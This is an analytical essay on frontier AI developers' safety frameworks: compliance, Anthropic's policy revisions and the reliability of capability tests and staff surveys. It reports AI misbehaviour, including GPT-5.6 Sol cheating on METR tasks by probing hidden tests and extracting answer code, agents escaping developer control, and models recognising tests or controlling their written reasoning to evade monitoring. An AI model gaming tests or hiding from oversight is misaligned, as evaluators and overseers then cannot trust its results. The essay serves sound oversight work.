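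Companies also sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic reported in its 2024 review that it had run a round of tests late, which clearly broke a rule, though the breach was minor. It also reported weak elicitation, which was probably worse for safety, although it is harder to say whether this broke a rule. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate reports of noncompliance and correct any noncompliance that staff can substantiate, but it doesn't promise in this clause to tell the public.

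OpenAI has admitted to much more serious problems since the Hugging Face hack. According to the complaint, it told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent is a safety failure, but it breaches OpenAI's published framework only if the company skipped a safeguard or step that the framework required.

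Outsiders cannot calculate how often companies break their own rules, because they know neither the number of breaches nor the number of occasions on which a company could have broken a rule. They learn of a breach when the company admits it, an employee discloses it, or the evidence is already public, as it was with xAI's MASK score. They rarely learn how many internal deployments or skipped tests went unreported. When a rule is vague, they may be unable to agree on whether a known event counts as a breach.

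Ranking companies by their known breaches would penalise those that report their own. Suppose a published rule applies 100 times at each of two companies. The first breaks it five times and reports four of the breaches. The second breaks it 20 times and reports none, but outsiders discover two. The public would count twice as many breaches at the first company, even though it broke the rule a quarter as often.

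The list could also make the industry look worse than it is. Watchdogs search for failures, newspapers report them, and hardly anyone writes about a test that took place on schedule. Some accusations may be wrong too. The known cases show that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee compliance, but not whether breaches are rare or routine.

Outsiders can estimate how often companies keep their promise to publish a safety framework, because anyone can check whether one has been published. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Stelling and colleagues name six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. At least 30% of the signatories had therefore missed the simplest commitment when the rating appeared.

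Checking promises about conduct inside a company requires access to its records. An auditor could list every release and large internal deployment in a year, pick a random sample, and check each sampled decision against the framework in force on the day it was made. Illinois's audits might eventually produce something like this, though the law doesn't require a random sample. The auditor would also need to settle on a reading of each rule before looking at the cases, or the audit would repeat the disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

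## What happens to a procedure's authority when it is rewritten

An auditor who checks a release against the framework in force that day may be using a text the company changed a week earlier. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In some revisions it corrected mistakes it had found by using the policy, and in others it withdrew a promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. A reader who sees only the latest version can't tell which kind of revision produced it.

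### Nine versions of one policy

The dates and most of the changes below come from the log that Anthropic attaches to the policy.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready before its models reached matching levels of ability |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
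| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise about defining tests early |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Shortened the list of thieves that Anthropic's security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added Risk Reports, a roadmap and conditional outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
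| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; changed who sees unredacted reports |

The best-known commitment dropped in a rewrite is Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 and now promises some modest measures whatever its rivals do. It recommends stronger measures to the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them alone. It also promises to delay a very capable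 model if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund trace the history of the old commitment's escape clause. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would also have to press the American government to regulate. Much of the retreat that people noticed in February 2026 had therefore been possible since October 2024.

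Williams and Freund describe the later change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add more if rivals do, or if it is well ahead. I expect this to matter most when little is known about the rivals, which is usually the case.

Under the old text, the strong safeguards stayed in place when there was doubt about a competitor, but the new text requires nothing extra of Anthropic unless it has strong evidence about its competitors.

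The security standard moved in the same direction. Anthropic still promises the protections it already has, but it now lists protection against theft by governments, which RAND calls Security Level 4, only among its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy, and Williams and Freund note that it didn't explain why.

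In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information.

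The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, and Anthropic keeps old goals online. A reader can compare the jailbreak-finding goal Anthropic set in February with its October claim to have met it. If Anthropic quietly lowered a goal, readers could catch the change fairly easily.

Version 3.4 gives outsiders slightly more information, because Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted the report. But the company only has to show the full report to 200 or more employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance as before. It relies on those readers to object if the public version hides too much, so the change reduces the number of people who can object.

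### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, with the stronger set of safeguards it calls ASL-3. Eight days earlier, it had changed that standard's security requirements.

Anthropic's security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff whom a capable government had recruited or coerced, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could now meet the standard even if it could not stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. In its log, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

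The company reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the AI research threshold, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

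This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but it is weaker on consequences. If a single thief posted the weights online, everyone would have access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. A company could still sensibly decide to spend its effort elsewhere. But it would be much easier to believe that this was Anthropic's whole reason for the change if the company had made it six months earlier. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording.

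Six weeks before that, in version 2.1, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It said thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is plausible here too, but the first model released under ASL-3 would have been the first chance to see whether Anthropic had tests ready for the next level.

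### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because progress could then become too fast for anyone to assess. Version 2.1 had two thresholds for this danger. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

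In February 2026, Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a single, higher threshold, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the former and gave an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also added a second route, a set of models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost.

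The July revision changed what AI progress is compared with. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without help from AI, but AI tools kept it level. This would meet the main numerical condition in version 3.1, because progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, so this case no longer qualifies. Anthropic must also think that further acceleration is likely, whereas before it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it.

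Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. A level trend might never start to rise. That is a good reason for the change, but the timing is awkward because the new wording took effect on 8 July and the next Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July.

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. It put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, which saw the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed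 the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The result is so close that a small change in the threshold's definition could decide whether the models had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic reported in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

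This finding counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies report danger more honestly when the report doesn't force them to stop. But the filing is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because companies selling shares face legal penalties for misleading investors, and some investors will regard faster research as good news.

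Nine months earlier, staff would have expected the same finding to mean either security against state-backed thieves or a pause.

### Promises in one document, duties in another

Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet its duties under California's SB 53, which took effect shortly afterward. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that sabotage their developer or escape its control. Some subjects Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy in 2026 therefore remain in the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

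Critics object that the detailed promises are voluntary while the binding document contains little. The Risk Reports' weighing of risks against benefits, the roadmap and the conditional promise to delay all come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 doesn't require any of these commitments, so Anthropic could probably break one without incurring the penalty for ignoring a framework.

Anthropic split the two documents because they have different subjects. It wants the voluntary policy to focus on its main measures against the worst risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The California law also covers much smaller disasters. A single document would have to use two definitions of catastrophe throughout, and lawyers would have reason to scrutinize every sentence about the company's ambitions.

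Moving the promises into the legal document would achieve less than it seems, although the critics are right about where the penalties fall. Even if Anthropic's pause commitment had been legally binding, the company could still have removed it in February 2026 under SB 53's 30-day rule for amendments. The law would only have stopped Anthropic from breaking the commitment while it was in force. Anthropic's voluntary rule is slightly stricter about timing, since it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

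### What medicine learned about changing the question

Medical researchers call a similar problem outcome switching. Before a clinical trial, they register the outcomes they will measure and say which one will decide whether the treatment works. Outcome switching means changing those outcomes after seeing the data and not saying so. If a drug does nothing, and each of twenty independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will, and a researcher who chooses the outcome afterwards can report that one.

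Ben Goldacre and colleagues measured how common this was in *COMPare* (2019). They compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with what the researchers had said beforehand. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them, even though all five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires researchers to declare such changes. Goldacre's team found problems serious enough for a correction letter in 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

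The standard doesn't forbid changes. Researchers sometimes learn that a measure is useless, and they may replace it if they disclose the change and the reason. The comparison with AI suggests five tests of a fair revision:

- **Timing:** the company makes the change before it knows the result that the change will affect.
- **Date:** it records when it made the change and keeps the old text available.
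- **Explanation:** it gives a reason that outsiders can assess, and says whether the new rule is stricter or looser.
- **Review:** someone who doesn't gain from the release examines the change.
- **Separation:** a looser rule doesn't apply to the model that prompted it. A stricter one can apply at once.

Separation matters most because a company can often predict a result it hasn't formally obtained. A medical researcher who can't see the data has little idea how the trial is going, but a developer watches its model improve throughout training, so it can tell when the model is nearing a threshold and move the threshold before the formal test. The change would then look proper because it was dated before the result, even though the company already had a good idea of what the result would be.

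In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, a model that passed the fixed procedure had a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. If, each time a model fails, the company has an even chance of revising the rule so that the model passes, then 120 dangerous models and 760 safe ones pass, and the chance rises to 13.6%. That is slightly worse than the 13.3% for a company with no fixed rule.

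### Applying the tests

Anthropic does well on dates. It keeps old versions of its procedure and logs the changes, which its board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It does worse on timing and separation.

| Revision | Timing | Explanation | Review | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Doubtful, eight days before a release | Yes, with reasons | Board, consulting the trust | No, it applied to Claude Opus 4 |
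| Anthropic rewrites the policy, February 2026 | Before any model crossed the upper threshold, but after leaders saw it coming | Mostly, but not for the dropped risk categories | Board, consulting the trust | Yes for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already judged under the old rule |
| Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold, July 2026 | Doubtful, a week before the next assessment date | Yes, with reasons | Board, consulting the trust | No, it applied to the models in the August report |
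| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Yes, OpenAI set the conditions in advance | OpenAI must announce any adjustment | No outside approval required | No, it could apply to a finished model |

The trust is more independent than the chief executive, but the company only has to consult it about a revision. An outside body with the power to delay a looser rule would satisfy the review test better.

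Anthropic's first recorded switch was smaller. In its 2024 review, it admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with others, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It thought the new tests were better, and they may have been. Unlike most of the researchers in Goldacre's sample, it disclosed the change itself.

It can also be hard to tell whether a revision is stricter. Before May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that significantly helped expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic lowered the damage requirement and raised the capability requirement, and it described the result only as a better match for the threat. A developer explaining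 a revision should say which known models would get a different verdict under the new text.

OpenAI's clause on rivals is closer to a planned exception than a revision. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is. These conditions are better than the broad escape clause in Anthropic's second version because they set a minimum level of protection. But that minimum is only as strict as the least careful rival's safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

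OpenAI's 2026 rewrite is harder to make fair. eWeek reported that by August the company was preparing a new framework as its models approached or reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Hugging Face hack had happened the month before, so OpenAI was writing the rules already knowing one result. It could hardly avoid this, because the 2025 version left a gap at Critical that someone had to fill.

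OpenAI could still pass the separation test by classifying the models behind the hack under the 2025 text and keeping its duty to halt development in force until outsiders had examined the replacement. New monitoring or security requirements could apply immediately. If OpenAI instead redefined Critical and then found that these models fell below it, readers would have good reason to give that finding little weight.

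### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought the company could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

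Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in his essay on the new version. He accused Anthropic of betraying the trust of people who had relied on its old promises, and argued that they should trust its new ones less. Williams and Freund concede part of this, writing that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct people who believed it was.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and published the procedure for amending it, which is a fair defence against the charge that it broke a rule. It answers Mowshowitz less convincingly, because a right to amend a promise doesn't make every amendment fair to those who acted on it. A landlord who may change the house rules with notice can still wrong a tenant who moved in because of one of them. Anthropic gained recruits and credibility from a commitment that looked firm but had an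 escape clause in a footnote.

The two assessments are more compatible than they sound. Williams and Freund mostly compare the new policy with an old one that Anthropic would not have followed, and the new one is probably better. Mowshowitz asks how much a reader should rely on the company's next promise, and the answer is less than before. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without adopting its reports and roadmap.

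One of Anthropic's remaining promises, to delay a very capable model while the company has a clear lead, may soon matter. Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold that defines such a model, or expected to soon. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. The promise now depends mainly on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is. The company could restore some trust by committing not to loosen this clause for any model it has already begun to train.

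## Whether the tests can support the verdict

A company can keep its thresholds unchanged, follow its procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model if its tests do not measure the danger.

### What a reassuring result assumes

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a developer relies on two assumptions when it declares a model below a threshold. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it doesn't show in testing. The second is that weaker warning signs will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for testers to notice them.

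The first assumption is shaky because a model's failure on a test may only mean that the testers missed an ability it has. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common memory flaw. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and all of them with several.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. That is right if a bound means a guarantee, though when testers seriously try to bring out an ability and fail, that is still some evidence that the model lacks it. For misuse, they accept that testers only need to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Testers often have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model that rarely refuses. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.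 Attackers' tools also improve with time, so a pass can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. For a model that might pursue its own goals, being better than human attackers isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no human has found.

A low score on a proxy task is also reassuring only if the harmful task requires the skill being tested. OpenAI's three cyber skills, for example, come from past incidents, but a model might find a method that human attackers never used.

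The assumption that warning signs will give enough notice fails if the dangerous ability follows them too quickly. A company that tests every six months can miss a four-month gap between the two. The warning sign and the dangerous ability can also arrive together if a single improvement causes both.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a strict version of this rule could stop much of the industry. Requiring developers to publish the list, without the automatic halt, would be easier to adopt and would still show readers which parts of a verdict nobody has measured.

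### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

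The result depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule requiring stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under a 40-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
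| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, with great uncertainty |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

A company that had written "40 hours" into its framework without saying how to score cheating could choose its verdict after seeing the scores. Fixing the scoring method in advance would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the measurement precise. If the threshold were 20 hours, the estimate under METR's standard method would be below it, but the interval would extend well above it. The rule therefore also has to specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. The cautious choice would be to treat the model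 as having crossed it.

How cheating should be scored depends on the danger being assessed. A customer who wants reliable software can reasonably count it as failure. But finding a way around the rules is part of the ability that worries someone who fears a model will break out of its test environment. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face hack. METR's tasks weren't designed to predict that, but a company that read 11.3 hours as a general sign of safety would have disregarded the cheating, which was some of the most relevant evidence.

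METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was sensible, but one of the main reasons to test each new model is to find out whether it departs from the trend, and the trend is least useful for that.

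### Novices in a laboratory

Biological tests have a different weakness, because most measure what a model can write, but the danger depends on what a person can do with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

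Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. The models were chosen partly for their scores on written biology tests, and their developers' safety filters were off.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Some of the work also depends on seeing how it is done, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

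The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. It is much weaker evidence on whether a low score means a model is safe, because it included only strong models.

The trial also doesn't show that AI gives no help. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

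One company's rule might allow release if a controlled trial finds no significant improvement in the main outcome, while another's might require evidence that the model doesn't double a novice's chances of success. On these data, a model would pass the first rule and fail the second. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. A release rule needs to specify just as precisely which outcome counts and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

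The models are also old now, most of them from the first half of 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. A malicious group might include someone with a biology degree, use a much better model, and know how to question it.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would distort the results of a test of whether it obeys harmful instructions. It might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which would distort the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

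Anthropic has studied the first possibility by suppressing the internal signals linked to Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. He agrees with Anthropic that the results aren't badly distorted yet. Still, this increase suggests that the ordinary tests may have made the model look somewhat safer than it is.

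GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR observed substantial "situational awareness" in the model, which gives some reason to doubt the first explanation.

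Counting such remarks can't separate the two, and a model's written reasoning will become less informative if the model can control what it writes there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, rates the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no deliberate underperformance, but it took this skill as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

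METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is strong evidence only if testers have independent reason to think they would have caught a model that was hiding something. They could check this by training a model to conceal a known ability and seeing whether their methods find it, though methods that catch a planted behaviour might miss one that arose by itself.

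### When the model passes everything

Some tests, which developers call "rule-out" tests, are useful only while models fail them. A score below a set level is meant to rule out a dangerous ability. A higher score doesn't prove that the model has the ability, but the developer then needs other evidence to rule it out. A test is called saturated once models routinely score above that level.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far this had gone. The table lists some of its tests for AI research and biology.

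| Test | Level that called for concern or further evidence | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best; 427 with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| A set of small AI research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Difficult virology questions with images | 22%, the experts' average | 48% |
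| Virus protocols written by experts with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 | 6.6 |

Only the last result, from people using the model over several days, was clearly reassuring. Anthropic had previously set the threshold for that test at fewer than 4.5 errors, then made it harder to reach after further analysis and expert advice. The change didn't affect the verdict, because 6.6 errors would have been reassuring under either threshold. Participants made fewer errors (5.6) with the older Claude Opus 4.5, but they had four days instead of three, which makes the two models harder to compare.

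Anthropic wrote that its automated tests of AI research ability no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, and that it would probably stop using them. It based its verdict mainly on a staff survey.

Anthropic's staff also relied on Claude to repair the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could influence the tests meant to measure it, but thought the risk low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the company had found no evidence of such intentions. This reasoning is a little circular, because some of the evidence about the model's intentions also came from evaluations. Using the model to find faults in a test seems fairly safe if a person checks each fault, but letting it decide which results to discard would need a separate check by people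 or by an unrelated model.

Later verdicts relied more on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, argues that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5's alignment risk partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save effort and are reasonable if the earlier verdict was sound, but any mistake in that verdict carries over to the new model. Some earlier verdicts were uncertain. In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

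In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but if a low score would have counted as reassuring and a high score is treated as inconclusive, the test can only support a release. A company can avoid this by stating beforehand what it would conclude from a high score, and by dropping the test if it would conclude nothing.

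### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its technical staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher in their field within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and concluded that none of the sixteen believed the model met it.

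METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in this survey. The most serious was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. If all sixteen respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous verdict even though its staff thought the model might well reach the threshold.

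The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. It also worried that staff could feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey, though it had no evidence of strong pressure in this case. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so the follow-up could lower the number of people who thought the model met the threshold but not raise it. Contacting all sixteen respondents would have been fairer and would have taken little extra work.

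One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted this response as negative, and expected the company to correct its report. An accurate summary would have listed fifteen negative answers after follow-up and one unclear answer.

The sample of sixteen was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all had clearly said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff might still have said yes, at a 95% confidence level. The company instead deliberately chose people in a mix of roles, because its heaviest users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. This made the group more representative but brought in people with less experience of the model. METR's earlier experiments with software developers made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

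Staff descriptions of the model are still useful, and more informative than the vote. Respondents said the model sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help, but struggled to revise its plans and keep track of large bodies of code. But these descriptions cover the model's weaknesses in February, and a verdict about the next three months also depends on how quickly better tools could make up for them.

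METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the published evidence didn't establish this. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and on the months people had used the model without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR (2026) had made a similar point in March about the risk of sabotage, writing that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

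Experience after a release is useful evidence, but it can't justify the decision to release. If the company needed that experience to be confident, the public was taking part in the test. A staged release would be more honest. The company would start with a small group that had agreed to take part, say in advance which problems it was watching for, and widen access only if none appeared. People outside the group would still be exposed to what the first users did with the model.

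### When judgement is good enough

A judgement that clears a model for release needs much better support than one that leads to more caution. Such a clearance is most acceptable when a mistake would do limited harm and the company could reverse it, for example when a few vetted customers use the model on the company's own servers. It is least acceptable when the company publishes the weights or when a mistake could help someone cause mass casualties. In those cases, sixteen employees' opinions shouldn't replace a test that no longer works. If the company can't build a better test in time, it should treat the threshold as crossed.

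In February the team that evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticised it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. That helps the people deciding. Outsiders also need a record that someone without a stake in the release can examine. It should include:

- each person's estimate as a percentage, written down before any discussion;
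- how the company chose these people and how long they had used the model;
- every answer that changed, with the reason and who had asked the person to reconsider;
- the best argument against the verdict, written by someone who believes it;
- any test result the company set aside, and whether it had said beforehand that it would;
- the planned launch date and any commercial reason for keeping to it;
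- what the company would expect to see if the verdict was wrong.

The company could publish most of this record without names, although colleagues might still recognise a dissenter in a group of sixteen. An outside reviewer should therefore hold the full version, and staff should be able to add to it without their managers' approval. Writing the record would take a day or two, which is little time compared with the months of work behind a new model.

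Estimates in this form would also let the company find out whose judgement to trust. The February survey asked about the following three months, so by May Anthropic could have compared the sixteen original answers to what the model had achieved with better tools.

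## Whether outside review changes what developers do

Even if an outside reviewer finds every fault in a developer's tests, the public may be no safer, because the developer can release the model anyway. How companies respond to the findings matters as much as how much access reviewers get, though supporters of independent verification mostly argue about access. There is little public information about how companies have responded.

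### What became of 1,120 findings

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how developers respond to outside evaluations in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and then narrowed the list.

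| Group | Findings | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met criteria for significant risk set in advance |
| With a documented response | 25 (14.0%) | The company publicly reported a specific, proportionate measure and attributed it to the finding |
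| Without one | 154 (86.0%) | Everything else |

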